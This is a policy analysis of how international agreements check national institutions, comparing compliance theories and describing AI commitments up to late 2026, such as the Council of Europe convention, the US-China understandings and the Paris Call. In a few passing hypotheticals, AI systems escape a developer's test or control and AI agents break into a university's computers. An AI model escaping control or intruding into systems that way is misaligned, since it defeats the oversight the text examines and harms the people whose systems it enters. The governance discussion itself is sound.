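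The consequences for the Data Protection Review Court are less clear. noyb argues that the court's independence depends on an executive order that Trump could change at any time. Christakis, Propp and Swire reply in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that the Supreme Court limited what Congress may impose on a president, but did not stop the executive from binding itself. A Justice Department regulation protects the judges, and the executive must obey its own regulations until it repeals them through a public procedure. The Supreme Court also left open whether Congress may protect people who only judge cases.

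Christakis and colleagues are probably right about the law, though they had recommended basing the court on an executive order and so are partly defending their own idea. Their argument shows that the judges' protection is valid, but not how long it will last. However, a government that wanted to remove the protection would have to do so publicly, so the Europeans would at least know.

The Europeans might find it harder to learn that the review court had become timid. The 2022 executive order encourages another body, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, to review the complaints system every year. Trump fired two of the board's members without cause (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). On 17 November 2026 an appeals court in Washington heard arguments about the removals. The members' lawyer argued that Congress had changed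 the board's statute to keep it independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). If the members lose, the Europeans will still have the board's reports, but the president will be able to dismiss board members for what they write.

### Who decides, and how fast can they change their minds?

The three methods differ most in what they treat as evidence and in what happens after a bad result.

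| | FATF evaluations | Convention on Nuclear Safety | EU adequacy decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Assessors, then the member governments together | Nobody formally; other parties question and comment | The European Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| Burden of proof | On the country under review | In practice, on whoever doubts its report | On the European Commission to find equivalence, then on challengers to show that it was wrong |
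| Main evidence | Laws, statistics, cases and interviews | The country's own report and its answers | Legal texts and official assurances |
| How soon a favourable judgement can end | At the next evaluation, about every six years in the current round; grey-listing can come sooner | Discussion every three years, with no verdict to withdraw | Immediately if the European Commission acts; usually years through the courts |

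The European Commission could suspend or repeal the adequacy decision without waiting for a judge, and EU law lets it act at once in an emergency. But it has good reasons to hesitate, because more than 3,700 organisations take part in the framework, and to act the Commission would have to admit that its own assessment was out of date. Nearly five months after the *Slaughter* ruling, the Commission's official expected no consequences for the framework, though she said the matter was under "ongoing assessment".

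A court has less reason to protect the arrangement, but it has to wait for somebody to sue. The first EU-US arrangement lasted fifteen years before the Court of Justice annulled it, and the second lasted four. Latombe's case is in its fourth year. Alliancy's *EU-Etats-Unis* notes that an annulment takes effect with no transition period. Waiting years for a judgment may be tolerable in data protection, because most people whose data an agency has collected suffer no immediate harm and a later judgment can still protect them. The wait would be far too long if the institution were meant to stop a dangerous project.

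### Which method would give a warning in time?

None of the three would reliably detect a failing institution before a catastrophe. A FATF evaluation comes closest, because the assessors ask for results and count missing evidence against the country. An evaluation of that kind might well have detected the failure of Japan's regulator, if the assessors had counted how often the agency overruled a utility and looked at how it treated the engineer who came forward in 2000. Peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety had the right standard but did not require Japan to prove that it met that standard. The European courts could have ended an arrangement that depended on such a regulator, but a judge who saw only the regulator's legal powers might have approved it, as the IAEA's team did.

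For rare disasters, the most useful evidence is probably how an institution handles smaller problems, some of which outsiders can create as tests. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, invented a construction company and applied for a licence to buy devices containing radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the licence within 28 days, without visiting the company or meeting its staff. The investigators altered the licence to remove its limits and could then have ordered enough material for a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactivity.

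The investigators had also applied to Maryland, which runs its own licensing programme, but they withdrew the application when officials there said they would inspect the company's premises before issuing a licence. Both regulators had the legal power to refuse a licence, and the federal one was a well-funded agency that other countries had imitated. Only Maryland's officials planned to check that the company existed, but a reviewer comparing the two regulators' statutes, budgets and independence would probably have preferred the federal agency.

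A test like this reveals only the failures that the testers think of. A government can also run one much more easily on its own agencies than on a rival's, where a false application would look like espionage. Rivals would have to agree beforehand to let each other observe exercises in their countries, and officials who expect an exercise may behave better than usual. Letting the observers choose the date and scenario reduces this problem, because the officials must then be able to stop the invented project at any time.

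## Does freedom over institutions weaken an agreement?

Letting each government choose its own institutions makes an agreement easier to join and carry out, but makes cheating harder to identify. Since the early 1990s, political scientists and lawyers have argued about the closely related question of whether states mostly keep their treaties because they intend to or because the treaties require little of them.

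### The case for leaving institutions open

A government will sign more readily if it can keep its own courts and ministries. The OECD's negotiators relied on this when they wrote the Anti-Bribery Convention in about six months. But freedom to choose the means will not persuade a government that dislikes the goal. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for rich countries and left the policies largely to them, but the United States never ratified it. The 2015 Paris Agreement attracted almost every state by letting each one choose its target as well as its policies.

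Local choice should also help governments comply once they have joined. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states rarely decide to break a treaty in cold blood. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes were American lawyers who had both served in government, and they trace most breaches to other causes:

- Ambiguity. World trade rules banned import quotas, so American trade lawyers invented an arrangement under which Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their sales. Whether this broke the rules was debatable.
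- Lack of capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of the members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help.
- Time. A treaty that requires deep social or economic change will take years to carry out, so an early snapshot makes compliance look worse than it is.

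If Chayes and Chayes are right, a state in breach usually needs clearer rules, money or expertise. Forcing it to adopt a foreign institution would add to the demands on officials who are already struggling. However, Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how far states comply with treaties in general. They find it more useful for improving treaties to assume that states tend to comply than to assume the opposite.

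### Shared goals, local methods

Gráinne de Búrca, Robert Keohane and Charles Sabel turned local choice into a model of how to run an agreement. In *Global Experimentalist Governance* (2014), they describe a cycle:

1. Governments and other interested groups discuss a problem that they see in broadly the same way.
2. They agree on open-ended goals.
3. National or local bodies pursue the goals, with considerable discretion over methods.
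4. These bodies report their results, and their peers review them.
5. The participants regularly revise the goals and methods in the light of the reviews.

One example is tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific, where crews set nets around dolphins to catch the tuna beneath them. In 1992 governments agreed to limit dolphin deaths. Each large vessel carried an observer and had its own limit, and a panel that included environmental groups reviewed the results. Deaths fell from over 130,000 in 1986 to under 4,000 in 1993, though much of this fall came before the agreement.

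De Búrca and her colleagues think the method works only if governments are too unsure of the solution to write complete rules in advance, but do not disagree about basic principles. Governments must also need the cooperation of outside groups. It helps if failure to cooperate would lead to an outcome everyone wants to avoid, which the three call a "penalty default". For the fishing countries, this was an American embargo on their tuna.

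Rivals facing a new and dangerous technology would easily meet the condition about uncertainty, but they would have more trouble with the one about outside groups if one of them did not tolerate independent critics. The cycle also works only if reviewers have failures to learn from. Fishing crews set their nets thousands of times a year, so reviewers could see which methods released the dolphins. Under a treaty against a single catastrophe, reviewers would have to learn from near misses, which governments are tempted to hide.

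### Are states only making easy promises?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply, but doubt that we can learn much from this. They imagine a school board member who compares concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, with concerts in a rival district that has kept up its support for music. She hears about equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, not realising that her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and may choose those they can keep without effort.

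Downs and colleagues call the missing variable depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. To show why depth matters, they model two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains most if it cheats while the other cuts. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the general point is that deeper treaties need stronger punishment.

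Their historical examples are more persuasive than the model. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent, so it would have been easy to keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its parties cheated. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian *Gorizia* were each 20 per cent larger than announced, and ambiguity or a lack of capacity can hardly explain the difference. When governments agreed to much freer trade in the 1990s, they also made it easier to punish violations.

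The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic arsenals at the end of the Cold War are awkward cases for this argument too, because they were deep and had no formal punishments. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was changing so much that the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they seemed. They may be right, but this kind of reply makes the theory hard to refute. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so a critic can reclassify almost any successful deep treaty as shallow.

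Depth is also separate from freedom over institutions. A treaty can demand a great deal, such as giving up nuclear weapons, and still let each state decide which office does the accounting. So the argument for enforcement does not directly support uniform institutions. But enforcement requires governments to recognise a breach, and freedom over institutions makes breaches harder to recognise.

*The Domestic and International Enforcement of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (Brewster, 2014) shows how freedom over institutions can weaken an agreement. The convention is clear about which laws a party must pass, but not about how much it must spend on investigating and prosecuting. If a government passes good laws but rarely prosecutes anyone, the other parties cannot easily tell whether it has broken the treaty, which makes it hard for them to retaliate.

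The history of tanker pollution rules suggests a way to reduce this drawback. Until 1978 the international rules mainly limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where few people could see it. Discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Any port inspector could check for these, and a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues cite research that found almost perfect compliance. The new rules left tanker owners less choice, but governments could still decide which of their agencies inspected the ships.

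Formal penalties can backfire, though. *Pricing Compliance* (Brewster, 2013) argues that a dispute procedure sometimes makes an obligation easier to breach, because a government that accepts the official remedy may suffer less damage to its reputation. That may be acceptable for tariffs, but it would be dangerous if a government could accept a penalty and keep running a forbidden project.

### What 234 treaties contain

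Data collected by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos help test both sides. She drew a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations and had separate teams code the problems states faced and the provisions they wrote. The figures below come from *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012).

| Subject | Agreements | With formal punishment | With help for states that struggle to comply |
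|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) | 1 |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) | 3 |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) | 1 |
| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) | 1 |
| All | 234 | 77 (33%) | 6 |

The last column is a problem for Chayes and Chayes. If states mostly broke treaties because they lacked capacity, negotiators should have provided for assistance in more than six of the 234 agreements. Three of those six, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, also provide for punishment. But governments can give help that a treaty does not mention, so the true number of agreements backed by assistance is probably higher.

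The table doesn't fully support Downs and his colleagues either. Two thirds of the agreements have no formal punishment, and security treaties, where cheating can be most dangerous, seldom have any. Koremenos suggests that states sometimes leave punishment out on purpose because everyone understands that it may follow anyway, and her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is plausible, but it means that we can't infer much from whether a treaty has a punishment clause without looking more closely at the case. Her definition of punishment is also broad enough to cover the Biological Weapons Convention, because a party may complain to the Security Council, even though any permanent member can block action there.

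Koremenos (2016) reports in *The Continent of International Law* that 63 per cent of disarmament agreements formally involve an intergovernmental organisation in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Negotiators of disarmament agreements seem to care more about outside monitoring than about written penalties.

Koremenos finds flexibility of some kind in 96 per cent of the sample, but she counts provisions such as expiry dates, escape clauses and rights of withdrawal, not freedom to choose domestic institutions. The data also record how governments designed agreements that entered into force, not whether they later complied, so they are good evidence of what negotiators thought they needed but only indirect evidence of what works.

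### When the worst performer sets the outcome

Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits. Most American drivers go a little too fast on the motorway, and the police tolerate this within bounds. Chayes and Chayes expect less tolerance in security treaties, but note that even there the United States put up with a long list of alleged Soviet violations without withdrawing. Those violations did not threaten the basic bargain, but a single failure might if the treaty's purpose were to stop something irreversible.

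In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer called this kind of problem a weakest-link problem and illustrated it with an imaginary low-lying island. Each inhabitant owns a slice of the coast and builds a sea wall along it. When a storm comes, the lowest wall determines how badly the whole island floods.

Scott Barrett applied the idea to treaties and other international efforts in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). His clearest example of success is the eradication of smallpox, which required every country to stop the disease. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Countries used different methods to find and contain outbreaks, but international commissions checked that each country had no cases left. Rich countries paid part of the cost in poor ones because they could stop vaccinating their own people only when the disease was gone everywhere.

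On Hirshleifer's island, people who build a lower wall than everyone else gain nothing but some saved effort, so the inhabitants need little punishment to cooperate. But if a government can gain money or military power by relaxing its controls on a dangerous technology, it has the temptation that Downs and his colleagues describe, and everyone's safety depends on the government that gives in to it.

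A simple calculation shows how much the weaker party matters. Suppose two parties each have an institution that prevents a catastrophic failure in a given year, with probabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, and that failures are independent between parties and across years. The chance of at least one failure in ten years is 1 − (*r*₁ × *r*₂)¹⁰. The values of *r*₁ and *r*₂ below are invented.

| First party's yearly reliability | Second party's yearly reliability | Chance of at least one failure in ten years |
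|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 10.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 2% |
| 99% | 95% | 46% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 41% |

If one party improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent and the other stays where it was, the risk falls by less than half. Making the first party perfect would reduce it only a little further, to 9.6 per cent. In the last two rows, the first party could reduce the risk much more by helping the second than by improving its own institution. Raising the second party from 95 to 99 per cent would reduce the risk from 46 to 18 per cent.

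This revives part of the case for assistance. From 1991 the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union, partly because the new states might have lacked the money or expertise to do it themselves. But those states were no longer its rivals by then, and a government may be reluctant to strengthen a competitor's institutions.

A clean record is also weak evidence of how reliable an institution is. By the same calculation, an institution that is 99 per cent reliable each year has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a failure, and one that is 99.9 per cent reliable has about a 99 per cent chance. Ten years without a failure would barely help an observer tell them apart, even though the first is ten times as likely to fail in any given year.

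### Do different institutions fail separately?

The assumption of independence is doubtful. If two countries copy the same regulator, they may also copy its blind spots and miss the same danger in the same year. Different institutions might avoid this, which seems a good reason to let each country choose its own.

The argument works only if one institution can catch what the other misses. Suppose each party alone controls the projects on its territory, and each is 99 per cent reliable each year. The chance of at least one failure in ten years would be 18 per cent if the institutions failed independently, but only 9.6 per cent if their failures always coincided, because the bad years would overlap. Diversity does not reduce the chance of a failure somewhere in this case, although two failures at once could do more damage than one.

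Now suppose that both institutions examine every project and either can have it stopped. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 per cent of 1 per cent, which comes to about 0.1 per cent over ten years. If they share all their blind spots, the ten-year chance is again 9.6 per cent. Diversity is very valuable in this arrangement. Parties to a treaty can get some of this benefit by giving each other's experts a role in checking their projects, as Argentina and Brazil did with their nuclear plants.

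Institutions that look different may still make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately to the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some inputs were difficult, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones. Two regulators with different structures could also miss the same danger if nobody yet understands it.

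### One government may be easier to watch

Parties can have the same right to inspect each other and still learn very different amounts. Without sending an inspector, rivals can learn a great deal about a country that publishes its laws and budgets, lets people sue the government and has a free press, but much less about a country that does none of this. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years. According to research that Downs and colleagues cite, the United States also missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty.

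Even an open government can leave its treaty partners unable to check compliance. In the 1980s Congress insisted that tests of President Ronald Reagan's missile defence system follow the traditional reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A nominally independent legal unit in the Defense Department checked every planned test against detailed rules. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were classified and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Some tests complied only because of design limits that outsiders could not necessarily see. Moscow could therefore follow the debate in Congress without being able to verify that the tests complied. The United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis.

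Unequal visibility can also distort comparisons. Journalists and courts in the more open country will expose more of its failures, so a simple count of known violations may make that country look worse. Its critics at home will use the same public record to argue that the other side is getting away with more.

Dai, a political scientist who compared how treaties gather information, contrasts the routine and special inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the weaker arrangements of most human rights bodies. A treaty between unequally open states would need inspections closer to those under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could list the records, sites and officials that each party must make available, so that inspectors do not depend on a local newspaper. The more closed government would have to disclose more secrets and might call the demand one-sided. Applying the same list to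 the more open party's classified projects would be a fair response, though that party's security agencies would dislike it.

### Do democracies make more credible promises?

Some political scientists think open institutions also make a government's word more reliable. James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who publicly commit themselves and then back down face "audience costs" at home, and that these costs are probably higher in democracies. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found some evidence that democracies are more reliable military allies. She compared what each alliance text required with what the allies did when war came between 1816 and 1944, and democracies were less likely to break their commitments.

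Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch (2004) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They concluded that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid, and argued that changes of government make their policies less stable. Leeds's test is closer to treaty compliance because she looked at the specific obligations. But wartime alliances are very different from agreements to regulate a technology, which depend on officials continuing to do a dull job for decades.

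In a review of the compliance literature, Simmons noted that regime type often stands in for deeper factors, such as liberal beliefs about the rule of law. In her 2000 study of monetary commitments, countries with a stronger rule of law complied more. Once she accounted for that, more democratic countries complied no more than less democratic ones, and may have complied less. Voters can punish a government for keeping a promise that costs them money as well as for breaking one.

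Autocrats are not necessarily free to break their word either. Jessica Weeks (2008) found that leaders of single-party governments could make threats about as credible as those of democracies, because party elites can remove a leader who performs badly. Her evidence also concerns military disputes, and elites who punish a leader for looking weak might not punish him for secretly breaking a treaty. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) found that even in democracies, audience costs clearly mattered in few crises, partly because leaders avoid making unambiguous threats.

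American history partly supports the sceptics. In 1971 Congress allowed imports of chrome from Rhodesia despite a UN Security Council ban that bound the United States. A federal appeals court held the next year that Congress could override the country's treaty obligations. Chayes and Chayes cite this ruling when they question whether democracies are more law-abiding. But the breach was public, so other governments could read the statute, protest and campaign for its repeal. Congress repealed it in 1977.

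## What have international agreements on AI left to each state so far?

By December 2026, governments had made several international commitments on AI. Nearly all let each state choose its own institutions, but most don't specify what those institutions must do. The Egmont Group, by contrast, lists three tasks that a financial intelligence unit must perform. Only one of the AI commitments is a treaty, and it was not yet in force.

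### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan have signed. Its objective is to keep activities throughout an AI system's life consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

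Article 1(2) obliges each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to the convention. The word "maintain" lets a government argue that its existing laws are enough. The measures should vary with the severity and likelihood of harm, which each government assesses itself.

Article 3 gives states even more freedom in how they treat companies. The convention applies in full to public authorities and anyone acting for them. For other private actors, a party only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. It must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time.

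Companies develop almost all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), so this choice largely determines what the convention achieves. One party could legally require companies to assess their models' risks while another published voluntary guidelines, and both could claim to comply. The Anti-Bribery Convention also lets states differ in how they treat companies, but it requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" sanctions. That wording gave reviewers a much firmer basis for criticising Germany's fines than the AI convention's "appropriate" would have.

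Article 3 also puts some activities partly or wholly outside the convention:

- National security. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law.
- Defence. The convention does not cover it at all.
- Research and development. The convention does not cover work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

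These exclusions are serious in a treaty about uncontrolled deployment, though they would matter little in one about biased hiring software. A military laboratory could build the dangerous system, or a system could escape its developer's control during a test. The exception for risky tests might cover an escape, but each government decides beforehand which tests are risky.

Article 26 is more specific and requires each party to have one or more "effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance. These must work independently and impartially, and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. A party could use a new AI agency, its data protection authority or several bodies together. A reviewer could assess these bodies against this standard, much as the EU's courts examined the American Data Protection Review Court.

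But each country's overseers check the obligations only as that country has put them into effect. If a government relies on voluntary guidelines for companies, even an excellent overseer will have little to enforce. Article 26 also does not mention a power to halt a dangerous system. The nearest provision is in Article 16, which obliges each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

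Each party must report on how it applies the convention to public authorities and companies, first within two years of joining and then periodically. A Conference of the Parties will monitor implementation, but it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio, and the EU is not a member. The text also adds a three-month waiting period, so the convention could not have entered into force before January 2027 even if four more ratifications had followed at once.

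Portfolio suggests that some governments are slow because domestic approval takes time, and that others may be wary of the Conference, which could gradually develop common expectations about what the convention requires. Such caution is understandable, since the OECD's guidance on company liability narrowed states' freedom in this way. China, which took no part in the negotiations, could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party agreed to invite it.

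### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

The United States and China have no AI treaty with each other. Their presidents have instead reached three understandings, which the governments announced in press statements and interviews.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same, in almost the same words |
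| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in major military operations | The two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

The clearest example is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each country can choose which human makes that decision. The statement plainly rules out a system that launches missiles automatically, but it does not define control. Suppose an AI system recommends a launch and gives a leader four minutes to approve it, with no other source of information. The leader formally makes the decision, but most people would hesitate to call this control. Neither country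 is likely to reveal enough of its nuclear command system for the other to judge whether a human controls the decision.

At the September 2026 summit between Xi and Donald Trump, both governments announced a new institution, a channel for handling AI incidents, and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement called the new talks an AI dialogue, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Trump uses his term for AI in general, so the two names may mean the same thing, but a text that officials had to apply would still need a definition.

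The Axios article *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese university's computers. Washington might regard this as a matter for the company and the university, while Beijing might expect a call within the hour, and neither would clearly be wrong.

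A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union specified much more. Each undertook to notify the other at least 24 hours before launching a strategic ballistic missile, and to give the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The Americans put the office that sends these notices in the State Department, and the Soviets put theirs in the Defence Ministry. Each side could tell whether a notice was late or incomplete. It could also detect launches with satellites and radar, so it would know if the other had launched without notice. States may have no similar way to detect an accident inside another country's AI laboratory.

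A channel is also useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. After the meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that they thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

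Bessent's account was more specific but not consistent. In one interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

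If a general ordered an air campaign in which drones chose their own targets, the campaign would satisfy the last version, because a human launched it, but would violate the first. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024, because a person can be involved in a decision without being able to change it.

According to Rediff, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi urged Trump to cooperate with China on preventing AI's security risks and keeping the technology "under human control". Xinhua's account is broader than Bessent's because it also covers civilian AI, and it uses the stronger word. But it describes what Xi proposed, whereas Bessent described what both presidents had agreed. The two accounts are compatible and quite possibly both accurate, but they do not establish a common text, so neither government could prove that the other had broken the agreement.

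Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when they would be negotiated. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The Paris Call

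On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 politicians, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose text appears in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. So did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations, according to the list in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Global News also names Japan as an endorser, but that list does not.

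The US and British governments are not on the list of signatories, although Bessent and the British prime minister took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes Macron as writing that he had secured commitments "from everyone". Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the EU had no official representative at the meeting, despite its role in writing AI rules for its members.

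The Paris Call is much more detailed than the Shenzhen understanding. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out the commitments, drawing on a French government communiqué:

- Evaluation. Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for assessing models, covering cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
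- Incidents. The signatories will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.
- Developers' duties. Companies will disclose known capabilities, limitations and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and set up ways to shut them down.
- Governments' duties. Governments plan to open secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers. They will also clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

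These functions are recognisable, and the signatories could assign them to very different institutions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). But most of the functions lack a standard. The Paris Call does not specify how serious an incident must be to require a report, or how quickly a company must be able to shut a model down.

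The shutdown commitment has a larger gap, because the developer is responsible for carrying it out. A company can install a working shutdown switch and refuse to use it. An agreement to prevent uncontrolled deployment would also need an official in each country with the power to make the company use the switch.

The promise about whistleblowers is the easiest to assess. One government might use an ombudsman and another a security agency's hotline. A reviewer could ask whether each channel keeps names confidential and what happened to the people who used it. Japan's nuclear regulators, who gave an informant's name to the company he had reported, would clearly have failed on confidentiality.

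Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the Paris Call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The French communiqué mentions no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews.

He is probably right, though the lack of sanctions seems less serious than the lack of reviewers. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery has few formal penalties, yet its examiners helped persuade Britain to replace its bribery law by repeatedly returning to the subject. The Paris Call has no such examiners. The public repository could do a small part of their work, since anyone could see which companies had published nothing.

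### Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus and hold a review conference every five years. The latest ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026.

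The conference gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference adopted no rules on the weapons themselves, so governments have no new rules to carry out at home.

Supporters of regulation had wanted much more. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The consensus rule allows a single state to block an agreement.

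The expert group had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding its legal status. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes the dispute. Drafts the group discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They relied heavily on national measures, such as legal reviews of new weapons, operator training, and limits on a weapon's targets and on where and for how long it could operate.

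If the final instrument keeps this approach, reviewers will have trouble comparing states. For example, since 1977, an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions has required its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Each state chooses who conducts this legal review and need not publish the result, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same drone without learning that they disagreed.

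The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is more precise. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and an engineer can usually tell whether a weapon was designed for that by examining it. Autonomy is harder to establish, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval before attacking may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore need to specify what records a military must keep of who approved each attack, and who else may see them.

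Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. She also regretted that procedural disputes had prevented the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention. The parties will therefore spend two years designing new rules without that review.

Some observers think states should consider a process outside the convention, according to InfoCom. Governments did this with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. They got a clear prohibition, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

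### Plans for a stronger institution

Several governments want an international body that could supply the missing standards. In September 2026, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, issued a statement at the United Nations asking members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems cross certain levels of capability. On the same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

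Canada has proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the body that monitors the global financial system. On 3 December its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the need urgent but did not directly answer whether the board would definitely be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Gulf News' *AI-assisted hackers target Canadian government, compromising data* reports that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree on a global "compact" on AI while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

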